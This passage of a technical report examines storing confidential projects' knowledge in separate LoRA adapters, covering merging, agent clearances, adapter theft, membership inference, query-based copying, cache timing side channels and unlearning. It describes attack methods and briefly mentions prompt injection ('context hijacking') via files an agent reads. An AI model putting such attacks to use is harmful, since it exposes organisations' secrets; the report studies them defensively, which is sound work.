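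When a question needs only one compartment, the gate should turn on only that compartment's adapter, even if the user is cleared for all the compartments. The training engineer loses nothing by this when asking about the data mix. The approach fails when the gate picks the wrong adapter or when the answer depends on both projects.

Rakotonirina and colleagues did find one kind of separately stored knowledge that combines well. A "cartridge" is a trained, compressed version of the cache that a model builds up as it reads a document. The server places several cartridges one after another, and the model attends to them as it would to several documents. With up to ten passages retrieved, the cartridges' score stayed at about 71 on TechQA and rose from 70.8 to 83.2 on a test about patient records. An operator can leave out a cartridge as easily as an adapter, so cartridges might suit compartments.

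However, cartridges lowered the model's general abilities by about 6%, and on a second model, Gemma-3-12B, they did considerably worse than LoRA even with one document. They also combine well only after "mixed training", and an operator would have to make sure this training never mixes documents from different compartments.

### Why merging fails

One hypothesis blames overlap between the adapters' updates. If two updates push the weights in similar directions, they may disturb each other, and a merging method that respects those directions should help. *PermDoRA* tested this by comparing the plain average, compressed with SVD, with a "geometry-aware" merge. The second method scales each update ΔWᵢ to unit length, giving v̂ᵢ, then combines the directions as

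v̂ = Σᵢ v̂ᵢ / ‖Σᵢ v̂ᵢ‖

and sets the overall size separately. On SimpleQA with Llama-3.1-8B, both methods answered 0.53% of the questions correctly with two compartments. With three, the figures were 0.527% and 0.525%. On Mistral, both were a little over 1.2%.

*PermDoRA* concludes that geometry is not the main cause of interference, but its null result is weak evidence for this because both methods failed. In the same study, Llama answered about 0.7% of questions correctly without any subject adapter and about 12% with one. If merging has destroyed the knowledge, a test can't show which method preserves more of it. A fair comparison would need merged adapters that still answer a decent share of the questions correctly.

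*PermDoRA*'s explanation for the tie is also doubtful. It says both averages come out the same because the updates are nearly collinear, but the average cosine similarity it measured on Llama was about 0.15. That is an angle of about 81 degrees, which is close to perpendicular. A simpler reason to expect similar results is that, for two updates of equal size, both methods give the same direction at any angle and differ only in length. At 81 degrees, the plain average is about three quarters as long as either update.

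*PermDoRA* suggests that the adapters interfere inside the model, where later layers process the sum of their effects in ways that simple geometry doesn't capture. This fits *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026), which traces a different side effect of merging to conflicts between representations in the final layers. *Will it Merge?* (2026) merged adapters that each held a single fact, and treats the ability to survive merging as a property that varies between adapters. If so, an operator might be able to test adapters for this ability before relying on them.

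A more practical idea is to train each adapter to leave the model's activations unchanged on text from other subjects, as *Palette* (2026) does. The operator can then add adapters together. So far this has worked for adapters that control when a model refuses a request. It might also work for adapters that store facts, and the operator could use public text as the "other subjects" so that no project's notes enter another project's training.

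### Questions that no single compartment can answer

In nearly all of these tests, one compartment held the whole answer to each question, so the tests measured whether adapters interfere with each other. The research director's question, whether the new chip suits the training recipe, is harder because the model must combine knowledge from two compartments to answer it.

In *SecureLLM*, Alabdulakreem, Arnold and colleagues (2024) tested this directly. They created three databases on unrelated topics, each with two or three tables, and trained a LoRA adapter on Llama-2-7B for each database. The model had to translate English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, without seeing the layout of the tables. Some questions spanned two or three databases. For example, finding the names of store managers in Texas together with those of teachers who met certain conditions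 required a query that joined the store's table to the school's, but neither adapter had been trained on both sets of table names.

Each answer's score was its edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn it into the correct query, divided by the size of that query, so zero is perfect. LoraHub, an earlier method that sums the A and B matrices separately, averaged 1.88. Adding the adapters' outputs at each layer averaged 0.78, and a simple average was about half as effective as adding in informal tests. The best method, a form of ensembling, runs the model once per adapter and uses each candidate token's highest score across the runs. It averaged 0.21, compared with 0.35 for a single adapter trained on all three databases.

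Two problems weaken this apparent advantage of composition over union training. The union adapter had not been trained on any questions that spanned databases, and it answered between 0% and 3% of them exactly right. Adding examples of such questions to its training raised the score to at least 98% on questions of the same form. Pooling the data evidently isn't enough. A person or model also has to write training questions that connect the compartments, and at the laboratory that writer would need clearance for both projects.

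Alabdulakreem and colleagues also don't report how many queries the combined adapters got exactly right. A distance of 0.21 means about a fifth of the query is wrong, and one wrong table name is enough to make a query fail. The combined adapters lost their advantage when ChatGPT rephrased the questions, with an average distance of 0.30 compared with 0.28 for the union adapter.

SQL also suits this method unusually well. At each point in a query, usually only one database is relevant, so its adapter is confident and the others are not. Taking the highest score therefore switches adapters mid-sentence. Switching this way might produce a list of the chip's features followed by the recipe's requirements, but it is much less clear that it could identify that the recipe needs more memory than the chip has. Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues concede in a 2025 version of *SecureLLM* that, for practical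 use, it is easier to put the database layouts into the prompt. For a question about two projects' documents, it is likewise easier to put the relevant passages into the prompt, if a search can find them.

### Agents with all clearances or one

An agent acts for a principal, the person or team that gave it the task. The simplest arrangement is to give the agent every clearance its principal has. The director's agent could then look up anything and might find connections between projects that nobody asked about. But its reports would carry all four labels, so only the director could read them. The agent is also a better target for attackers, because someone who plants instructions in a file it reads can direct it to any of the four projects. Jayaraman and colleagues mention this kind of attack, called context hijacking, and suggest that operators may have to narrow what each agent can see.

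The alternative is to give an agent only the clearances its task needs. Suppose that 90 of the director's next 100 tasks need one project and ten need two. An agent with all four clearances would have access to four projects' secrets in every task, or 400 instances of access across the 100 tasks, while agents with only the clearances they need would have 110. Their reports would also carry fewer labels. Alabdulakreem and colleagues describe the same idea for people. A user with access to A, B and C who is writing to someone with access to A and B would load only A and B. The principal or a system outside the agent should choose the clearances, because an agent that can request any clearance at any time effectively has them all.

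Narrow clearances affect how compartments should be combined. If every task needs only one compartment, four separate adapters are enough and none have to be merged. If tasks need arbitrary pairs and triples, the laboratory may use most of the 15 possible sets of compartments, and union training would then lose the advantage it had when only four people needed adapters.

To answer the director's question about the chip, agents could combine information from the two projects as text. One agent, with only the method adapter loaded, writes down how much memory the recipe needs and which number formats it uses. Another, with only the chip adapter, writes down what the chip offers. A third uses the bare base model to compare the two notes. The server never runs both adapters together, so they can't interfere, and the third agent, the only one with both clearances, sees two short notes instead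 of two projects' files. Its answer still needs both labels. The weakness is that someone has to know what to ask for. If the recipe depends on a chip feature that neither note mentions, the third agent will miss it.

The 2025 version of *SecureLLM* offers a check for messages that agents send to people or to each other. The check compares how well the model predicts a text with and without a compartment's adapter, and treats a large improvement with the adapter as a sign that the text draws on that compartment. At separating a compartment's text from the others', it scored 98% to 100% on the three databases, where 50% is chance, and 100% on fan fiction set in the worlds of Harry Potter, Marvel and DC. Projects in one laboratory share far more vocabulary than these fictional worlds do, so the laboratory should expect more mistakes. The program that runs the check also needs access to every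 adapter.

### A test that could settle it

To show that composition can match union training, an experiment would need questions that depend on two compartments at once. The researchers could invent documents for four projects, so that no base model has seen the facts, and write three kinds of questions about them. Some would require facts from only one project, and others would require a fact from each of two projects. The hardest would require combining two such facts to infer a third, such as whether a recipe that needs 96 gigabytes of memory can run on a chip that has 80. Removing either adapter should reduce accuracy on the hardest questions to the level of guessing, which would confirm that they need both.

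The experiment should then compare two union adapters with four other methods: merged adapters, an ensemble, agents that exchange notes, and retrieval from both projects' documents. One union adapter would train only on the pooled documents. The other would also train on questions that connect the projects, but not the ones used in the test. Without this second adapter, composition might score higher only because the union adapter was badly trained, as may have happened in *SecureLLM*. Each single-project adapter should first answer most questions about its own project correctly, or the results will be as hard to interpret as those in *PermDoRA*.

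If accuracy is around 80%, 1,000 questions of each kind would be enough to detect a difference of about four points. Composition would match union training if its accuracy stayed within about four points for two, three and four projects, on both the easy and the hardest questions, and over several training runs. The test should also use a current base model, because the published tests of merged facts used models of at most 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might be better at using two adapters together, or might need only the notes.

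## What a stolen or heavily queried adapter gives away

The access checks described so far work only on the organisation's own server. Someone who copies an adapter file can run it on another machine, where nothing checks clearances or records questions.

According to *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, confining sensitive knowledge to separate adapter files makes it easier to control access and aim defences. A thief who copies the invented laboratory's data adapter gets nothing from the other three projects, whereas a copy of one model trained on everything would expose all four. But each adapter gathers a whole project's secrets in a small file, and the thief can use the table that maps projects to adapters to find the right one. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* doesn't consider this drawback because it assumes that attackers can only query the model and never obtain an adapter's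 parameters.

Separation also limits a theft to one project, but only if each adapter has its own encryption key and doesn't share server memory with the other three.

### An 84-megabyte file

An adapter of rank r on one matrix has r(d_in + d_out) parameters, where d_in and d_out are the lengths of the vectors that the matrix takes in and puts out. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. In each layer, these lengths add up to 26,624 for the four attention matrices and 55,296 for the three MLP matrices. A rank-16 adapter on all of them therefore has

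16 × (26,624 + 55,296) × 32 ≈ 42 million parameters

At two bytes each, that is 84 megabytes. The base model takes up about 16 gigabytes, roughly 190 times as much.

A developer can slow the theft of a large model by capping how much data may leave its servers. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, copying a trillion-parameter model of two terabytes would take 200 days, which gives the security staff time to notice. An 84-megabyte adapter would use less than 1% of one day's limit. An adapter for such a large model would be bigger, but even a two-gigabyte one would take under five hours to copy. Making the theft of 84 megabytes take 200 days would require a cap of 420 kilobytes a day, which about 140 ordinary answers of three kilobytes each would use up.

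A thief may be able to shrink the file further. Tan and colleagues found that an adapter stores only a few bits of information per parameter, while the file uses 16 bits for each. Rounding every parameter to four bits would reduce the file to 21 megabytes, but might make the adapter less accurate.

The thief also needs the base model. If it is an open model such as Llama, the thief can download it, load the stolen adapter and start asking questions the same day. If it is the laboratory's own unreleased model, the thief has to steal that too, and the cap on outgoing data becomes useful again. AI laboratories are therefore better protected against this theft than organisations that build on open models.

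A thief who could reach the project's original notes would usually prefer them to an adapter, since the notes are complete and contain no invented answers. An adapter therefore adds risk mainly when the notes are better guarded than the server running the adapter.

### What the weights show by themselves

An adapter's weights can reveal which dataset it was trained on, even if the project's name is removed from the file. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters on a model of 0.8 billion parameters, two for each of 18 public datasets. A simple classifier trained on one adapter per dataset correctly identified the dataset behind each of the remaining 18, using only summary statistics of the weights, such as the size of the update in each layer. It was still right every time when Rane added a third adapter per dataset, trained on a fresh sample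 of the data. So a thief who stole last month's method adapter could probably pick out this month's from a folder of unnamed files.

Guessing the subject of an unfamiliar dataset was harder. With five subjects to choose from, the classifier working from the weights was right 42% of the time, and the margin of error included the 20% expected by chance. Using the model's answers to 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine," it was right 64% of the time. But Rane's subjects included medicine, computer code and short stories, which differ far more than four projects in one laboratory do.

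*W2T* (2026) also predicted an adapter's performance and attributes of its training data from its weights. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimated how many images were used to train an image model's adapter, mostly from the overall size of its update. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes an extra adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own fine-tuning, including what topic it covered. None of these details would give a thief a secret recipe, for example, but a thief who has the base model can learn more by querying the adapter directly.

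### Recognising training texts

Membership inference, which auditors can use to check that adapters are separate, also works as an attack. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tried fifteen versions of the attack on three older models, the largest being Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. They trained adapters on news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions, with 8,000 to 10,000 examples of each.

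The best attacks compare how easily the model predicts a text with and without the adapter. If the base model is openly available, a thief can use it both to run the adapter and to make this comparison.

After three passes through the data, the best attack on Llama-2 scored between 0.72 and 0.78 on the three datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the base model for comparison, the best scores were 0.69 to 0.74. After ten passes, the number *AdapterSwap* used, the scores approached 1. In *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), the attack also improved as the adapter's rank rose to about 50, then levelled off.

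The attacker must already have a candidate text, which limits what the attack can reveal. But a spy who has bought a supposed copy of the laboratory's recipe could use the attack to check whether it is genuine. A score of 0.78 is too low to judge a single document reliably. If the spy had ten documents that were either all real or all fake, averaging the results would raise the score to about 0.99, assuming that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

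### Extracting training texts

Two studies disagree about how readily an adapter reproduces its training data. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, had each model write 1,000 texts from an empty prompt, and ran a plagiarism detector on them. When they trained all the weights and repeated every paper 20 times, the detector classed more than half the texts as paraphrases of the training data. When they used LoRA, it found almost no plagiarism, whatever the size of the model or the number of repetitions. In another test, on medical conversations, the LoRA models' output stayed below their threshold for close similarity whether they trained on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples.

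Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, also found that LoRA memorises less than full fine-tuning, but the amount it memorised was not negligible. They mixed real medical records into the training data, then gave the model the opening of a record and counted how often it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The table shows their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

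| Rank | Records included once | Records repeated ten times | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21% | 51.1% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 50% | 53.0% |

Bossy and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is too small to show the effect. The attacks also differ, since having the real opening of a record helps an attacker a lot. An outsider wouldn't have that opening, but a former employee might remember how the method team's reports usually begin.

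Both studies are less reassuring for compartments than they look, because they treat memorised text as an accident, whereas an organisation deliberately trains facts into a compartment's adapter. A thief can get at those facts by asking questions, without recovering any document verbatim. The thief must still tell true answers from invented ones, but comparing the model's confidence with and without the adapter may help.

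### Copying an adapter through its answers

An attacker can also copy what an adapter does by querying it, without taking the file. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) copied LoRA adapters for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as species of bird. Knowing only the category names, they generated artificial pictures, sent up to 10,000 of them to the classifier, and trained their own adapter on the answers. With the same base model, their copies reached 86% to 97% of the original's accuracy, depending on the dataset. With a different base model, the best copies reached 49% to 76%.

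A language model's adapter is harder to copy in full than an image classifier, which only picks a label from a fixed list. An adapter trained on project notes holds thousands of separate facts, and the attacker has to think of questions that bring them out. The attacker also needs access to the adapter. A cleared employee who can already open the notes gains little by copying the adapter through queries, so the attack is more likely to come from a hijacked account or an agent under someone else's control.

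### Leaks between users of one server

Cloud companies run many customers' adapters together on the same processors, as *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes. If those customers also share a cache of recently processed text, unusually fast replies can let an attacker guess another customer's prompt piece by piece. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) cites two attacks that reconstructed other users' prompts this way. The attacker in *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) is a customer with no special access who can time replies to the millisecond. According to *Mirage* (2026), an attacker might recover an operator's standing instructions or part of a private document.

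*CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the strength of the signal depends on model size, text length, hardware and server load. On a busy server, waiting times hide the difference between a cached and an uncached reply, though an attacker can presumably wait until the server is less busy.

These measurements concern text in prompts, not knowledge in adapters. The cached numbers also depend on which adapter produced them, so a correctly built server can't reuse the chip adapter's cache for a question to the data adapter. The danger is greater among users who share an adapter or the bare base model. For example, if an agent uses the base model to compare notes from two projects, those notes enter a cache that every other user of the base model might be able to probe.

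An operator can prevent this by mixing a secret value, called a salt, into the cache's lookup keys, with a different salt for each compartment. Compartments then never share an entry, even for identical text. This is slower because the server has to process the same text again for each compartment. *Governing the KV Cache* notes that salting doesn't work for caches that reuse text that is merely similar, so an operator with secrets should turn those caches off.

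### Locks and limits

Encrypting stored adapters adds little delay, since a server can decrypt 84 megabytes in a fraction of a second. But the server has to decrypt an adapter to use it, so an intruder who controls the server can copy it from memory. Some processors can keep their memory encrypted while they work, and an operator can release the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. These measures protect the adapter even from the machine's administrators, but they require special equipment and reduce speed somewhat. They don't limit what people with a valid login can learn from the adapter's answers.

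Query limits slow down that kind of leak, but they can't protect a secret that fits in one answer. Suppose an adapter holds the equivalent of 10 megabytes of text and each answer reveals three kilobytes of it. An attacker would need about 3,300 answers, which would take about a month at 100 a day, and longer in practice because answers overlap. But a limit low enough to slow an attacker would also delay research agents, which may ask hundreds of questions in an hour.

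Wang and colleagues tried a different defence, in which the server chooses at random between two adapters trained to be accurate but to disagree as much as possible. It cut the accuracy of a copy made by an older attack from 71% to 21% on pictures of birds. The copy made by their own strongest attack lost only about 10 points of accuracy when the attack used the same base model.

### Training an adapter to remember less

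Ran and colleagues also tested changes to the training itself. The table gives the score of their best attack on Llama-2. Dropout switches off a random share of the adapter's connections at each training step.

| Training method | News | Conversations | Medical questions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, three passes | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 | – |
| 95% dropout | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.69 | Hardly any |
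| No adapter on two of the three MLP matrices | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | Somewhat worse on medical questions |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | Perplexity 4% to 15% higher, training 7 to 31 times slower |

Stopping training early also helps. Bossy and colleagues found that, after a certain point, further training increased memorisation without noticeably improving the model's accuracy.

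The losses in performance look small because these tests mostly measured general skill. Sorting news articles doesn't require remembering any particular article, but answering questions about the method project requires remembering its notes. An adapter may barely learn a fact that the notes mention only once, so training it for fewer passes would make it less useful to the training engineer as well as to the thief.

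An adapter meant to teach only a skill is best trained with a method that doesn't also store facts from the training data. Tan and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a correct answer instead of showing it the answer. Both reached about the same accuracy at arithmetic, but reinforcement learning stored about a third as much information about individual training examples. It stored none of the secret numbers they had planted in the training data, because the model almost never guessed them and so almost never got a reward.

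### Differential privacy and repeated facts

Jayaraman and colleagues reject differential privacy for access control because its protection is only probabilistic. As an extra precaution against theft it doesn't have to be perfect, but it protects the wrong thing. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. Training is differentially private if, for any set of possible results O,

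P(result from D is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in O) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7, leaving δ aside. This is good protection for a patient whose details appear in one record.

The recipe may appear in ten of the method team's notes. Removing it would then mean changing ten records, which raises the limit from e, or about 2.7, to e^10, or about 22,000. To bring the limit for the whole recipe back to 2.7, the laboratory would have to set ε to 0.1. In Ran and colleagues' tests, perplexity on medical questions was 69% higher at that setting than without differential privacy. The laboratory may also not know how many records to count, because the recipe could appear in different words in emails, code comments and meeting notes. Bossy and colleagues point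 out that it can be unclear where a secret begins and ends in ordinary language.

Differential privacy lets a model learn what many records have in common while hiding what is specific to any one of them. A model trained on hospital records this way can learn medical knowledge while hiding details about individual patients. In the method project, however, the recipe is what the records have in common, so differential privacy isn't designed to hide it. Adding enough noise to hide the recipe from a thief would also hide it from the training engineer, because both get their answers from the same weights.

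## Withdrawing knowledge by deleting an adapter

An organisation may have to withdraw knowledge after training a model on it, because a partner's contract ends, a regulator orders the organisation to erase records, or someone finds a recipe misfiled among the data notes. Deleting an adapter keeps its knowledge out of all later answers from the organisation's own server, but doesn't remove any copy a thief already has.

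### Three kinds of revocation

The amount of work depends on what the organisation wants to withdraw.

| Goal | One adapter per compartment | One model copy per group of users | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one user's access | Edit the list of clearances | Close the user's account on that copy | Change the user's role or key |
| Remove one document | Retrain one adapter | Retrain every copy that learned it | Retrain the model, or try to make it forget |
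| Close a compartment | Delete its adapters | Delete or retrain every copy that learned it | Retrain the model, or try to make it forget |

Separate adapters make it easy to end a user's access. The server stops loading the adapter for that user at the next query, as long as it checks the current access list instead of relying on an old login token. The user's agents must lose the clearance at the same time.

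With separate model copies, removing one of a person's clearances can mean training a new copy. If the invented laboratory's research director loses access to the chip project, the director can no longer use the copy trained on all four projects. No existing copy covers just the other three, so the laboratory has to train one. With a shared model, the software can send a different role immediately, but the model still has to limit its answers to what that role allows, and a key like *SudoLM*'s can't be changed without retraining.

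Removing a document is where copies cost the most. Withdrawing a single data note means retraining three full models.

### Why deletion can be exact

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, define exact deletion by comparison with a model that never had the data. Let 𝒜 be the training procedure, D all the training data and F the part to remove. A deletion procedure U is exact if

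U(𝒜(D), F) = 𝒜(D without F)

Suppose the laboratory closes its method project. The frozen base was never trained on the method notes, and the other three adapters were trained from that base on only their own files. The base and those adapters are the same as if the method project had never existed, so deleting the method adapter meets the definition without further computation.

An operator who deletes an adapter must also refit the gate, because *AdapterSwap* fits its gate on sample documents from every compartment. Refitting takes little compute. To remove a single document, the operator has to train a new adapter from the base model on the remaining documents. Training the old adapter further on those documents isn't enough, because its weights already depend on the deleted one.

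Fleshman and colleagues tested this kind of removal in 2024 by taking documents out of an adapter's training data, retraining the adapter, and repeating their half-document test on the removed documents.

| Base model | Perplexity before removal | Perplexity after removal and retraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.7 | 25.8 | 15.2 times as high |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 15.4 | 11 times as high |
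| Llama-2 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 6.6 times as high |
| Falcon | 2.9 | 13.4 | 4.6 times as high |

This comparison is fairer than the access test, which used another website's adapter as the baseline, because the retrained adapter still captures how the same website's pages are usually written. For Gemma, perplexity was 25.8 here and 68.0 in the access test, so much of the 68.0 probably came from a badly matched adapter. The guarantee comes from the retraining, since high perplexity alone wouldn't rule out a remaining trace of the document.

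Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less computing than fine-tuning on the whole collection. An operator can reduce the computing further by splitting a compartment into smaller parts, each with its own adapter. Fleshman and colleagues found that splitting hardly changed the total training time, but it gives the gate more adapters to choose between.

Sometimes a document must be removed from a model before anyone can retrain it. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, divide the training data into slices and train the LoRA parameters of one layer at a time. The first layer they train learns from slice 1, the next from slices 1 and 2, and so on. To remove a document in slice 3 of 5, the operator switches off the parameters of the last three layers trained and keeps those of the first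 two, which were trained without it. The deletion is immediate and exact, but the model's answers get worse.

Deleting data from slice 1 would switch off everything, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues train several versions with the slices in different orders and use whichever version loses least after a deletion. An operator who can guess which documents are most likely to be withdrawn can also put them in the last slice.

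### Making a shared model forget

If a single model has learned all the sensitive knowledge, exact deletion means retraining it without the unwanted data. Approximate unlearning takes less compute, because it only adjusts the trained model until it no longer shows the knowledge. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, usually alongside ordinary training on other text to protect the model's general ability. Another method, RMU, trains the model to produce scrambled activations on text about the unwanted subject.

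Such methods often hide knowledge without removing it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that correctly answered 64.4% of four-option questions on hazardous biology. After RMU it answered 29.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned it on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous material, and its score rose to 61.6%. Those examples can't have taught it the answers, so the answers must still have been in the weights. They also restored the original score without changing any weights, by removing certain directions from the model's activations.

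Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a more systematic test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They made models unlearn a collection of unrelated facts, retrained them on four fifths of those facts, and tested them on the remaining fifth. Because none of the facts helps in guessing another, retraining should not improve accuracy on the remaining fifth if unlearning had removed them all. For facts learned in pretraining, the models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy they would have had without unlearning.

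Facts learned in fine-tuning, which are more like an organisation's secrets, were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then applied three unlearning methods. With two of them, accuracy stayed below 35% even after retraining, little better than that of a model that had never seen the birthdays. But they used only one such dataset. When they trained a model to store birthdays in its earlier layers and hide them in its later ones, retraining raised its accuracy from 35% to 83%.

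The best methods of 2026 resist this test much better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain the earlier failures by looking at the directions in which a model's activations vary. Most of the variation lies along a few dominant directions shared by many texts. Older methods mainly change those, and an attacker's training on almost any similar text changes them back. Their approximation for the share of a change that the attacker reverses along direction k is

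recoveryₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of training steps in the attack and c is a constant. If an attack has reversed 95% of the change along a dominant direction, it has reversed only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, MCU, therefore makes its changes along the minor directions rather than the dominant ones. They combined it with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking trains the model's MLP blocks to give unrelated outputs on the unwanted text, and CIR removes the dominant directions from each training update. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy after unlearning and then after Deeb and Roger's retraining test.

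| Method | Hazardous biology | Hacking | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9%, then 58.8% | 27.3%, then 55.8% | 27.0%, then 51.5% |
| With CIR | 22.1%, then 29.7% | 20.2%, then 37.2% | 32.7%, then 39.4% |
| With CIR and MCU | 22.8%, then 26.4% | 25.9%, then 31.6% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

With all three techniques, the retrained model scored close to chance on biology, and its general knowledge score fell by less than two points. This is progress, and an organisation that can't afford to retrain a shared model should probably use something like it, though it isn't a guarantee. Xiao and colleagues focused on retraining attacks and left jailbreaks to future work. Deeb and Roger warn that a model could pass their test with the facts still in it, if each were stored in a different place. By comparison, removing a GRAM module resisted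 fine-tuning about as well as never training on the data, according to *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

Some unlearning methods also use adapters, but with these methods, deleting the adapter brings the knowledge back. *BLADE* (2026) trains a LoRA adapter to make a model forget and leaves the original weights unchanged. It lists this as an advantage because an operator can easily undo a mistake, but anyone who obtains the files can undo the unlearning just as easily. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve the word "unlearning" for results that match retraining without the data, and call most of the rest suppression or editing.

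### Copies that survive

Deleting the method adapter from the server doesn't delete copies or anything else made from it. The laboratory may have backups on other machines. If it encrypted them all with a key used only for that project, it can make them unreadable by destroying the key. Unencrypted copies, such as one an engineer left on a test machine, would still be readable.

Merged adapters are a problem if the operator kept only the merged version. When the merge is a plain average ΔW of k adapters, the operator can take out adapter u by computing

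(kΔW − BᵤAᵤ) / (k − 1)

but this needs BᵤAᵤ. Kuo and colleagues discard the separate parts to save space, and recreate one when they need to subtract it. They have to repeat its training exactly, on the same data with the same software and hardware, so they must keep the data until the deletion is finished. Subtraction also fails for merging methods such as TIES, which choose the sign of each number by looking at all the parts together. The deleted part would have influenced what remained of the others. An organisation with a few dozen small adapters can avoid all this by keeping them separate and merging the survivors again.

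Union adapters can't be separated by project. If the laboratory had trained all 15 possible adapters, it would have to discard eight when the method project closed: the one for method alone, three for pairs, three for triples and the one for all four projects. The other seven were not trained on the method notes and cover every remaining combination of clearances. Removing a single method document would take more work than closing the project, since the laboratory would have to retrain all eight.

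More realistically, the laboratory has union adapters only for the sets of clearances its people hold. Closing the method project would then remove two of them, the training engineer's and the director's. The engineer could switch to the existing data adapter. The director would need a new adapter trained on the other three projects, starting from the frozen base because the old union adapter still contains the recipe.

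Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, spreads knowledge further. If the laboratory used the method adapter to write training examples for a smaller, faster model, that model has learned indirectly from the method notes. To withdraw that knowledge, the laboratory would have to retrain the smaller model without those examples.

Saved outputs are probably the most common leftovers. They include reports, chat logs, agents' memories, and the questions and summaries generated to train the adapter. Most are ordinary text files that are easy to delete but hard to find.

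### Records that could prove a deletion

Nobody can prove a deletion by inspecting the remaining weights because, as *Machine Unlearning* (2023) explains, training with and without a given record can lead to identical weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that the proof has to come from auditable evidence that the model's owner carried out the right procedure. The owner has the data and could fake this evidence, so the auditor may have to guard against that.

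*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that records such evidence during training. For each small batch, it logs which examples were included, the random seed, the learning rate and the position in the training run. It also stores hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if a file changes, and a checkpoint from before the unwanted data first appeared. To delete examples, the system repeats the training from that checkpoint with those examples blanked out. In a test on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it removed 5% of the examples, and every number in the result matched a separate run that also left them out. The records took up only 4 megabytes.

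The repeat took 52 minutes, compared with 53 for the original run. If deleted examples are scattered at random, removing m of them requires repeating about m/(m + 1) of the training on average, which is half the run for one example and 95% for 20. This would be a heavy burden for a large shared model but hardly matters for an adapter that trains in an hour. Abdullah X tested only training on a single processor, and most large models are trained on many.

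The method proves that one training run left out the data. It doesn't cover backups, caches or other copies, so the laboratory would also need a record of lineage:

- for each adapter, the exact base model, the training files and the hash of the result
- for each merged adapter, union adapter, distilled model or generated dataset, everything it came from
- for each saved answer, the adapters that produced it and where the answer went

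An administrator closing the method project would start with its notes, use the records to find everything derived from them, and delete or retrain each item. American rules already require people who paraphrase classified documents to list their sources, and these records extend that practice to models. But an administrator can't use them to find a copy that nobody logged. The records are also sensitive, since a list of deleted files may show what the project was about.

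Regulators have ordered companies to delete models, but have asked for simpler proof. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo app. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) quote the settlement as covering models developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric data. Similar wording would cover a union adapter and perhaps a distilled model. An FTC letter describes sworn statements confirming the deletion as the evidence. A settlement with Weight Watchers, described by Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, also required the company to destroy models built on children's data. Such orders may become rarer. In 2026 Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, said people regard them as "the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

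European authorities can also order a developer to erase a model it trained on unlawfully processed personal data. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024) notes that authorities must consider whether erasure is proportionate and whether retraining would be enough. The underlying European Data Protection Board (EDPB) opinion (2024) mentions unlearning as something developers could assess when people complain that a model reproduces their data, but the passage sets no test for whether the unlearning worked.

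These rules protect personal data. For trade secrets and classified material, no official standard appears to accept technical proof that a model has lost what it learned. Separate adapters fit existing security practice better than a shared model, because an adapter is a file, and security officers already have procedures for destroying files and signing for their destruction.

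## The cost of running many variants and upgrading their base model

Adapters usually cost much less to run than full model copies, because all the compartments share one base model. Each new compartment adds a fairly small file to the server instead of another whole model. However, the saving disappears if the compartments can't share hardware. Changing the base model also makes every adapter obsolete.

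### Memory for 4, 15 and 100 compartments

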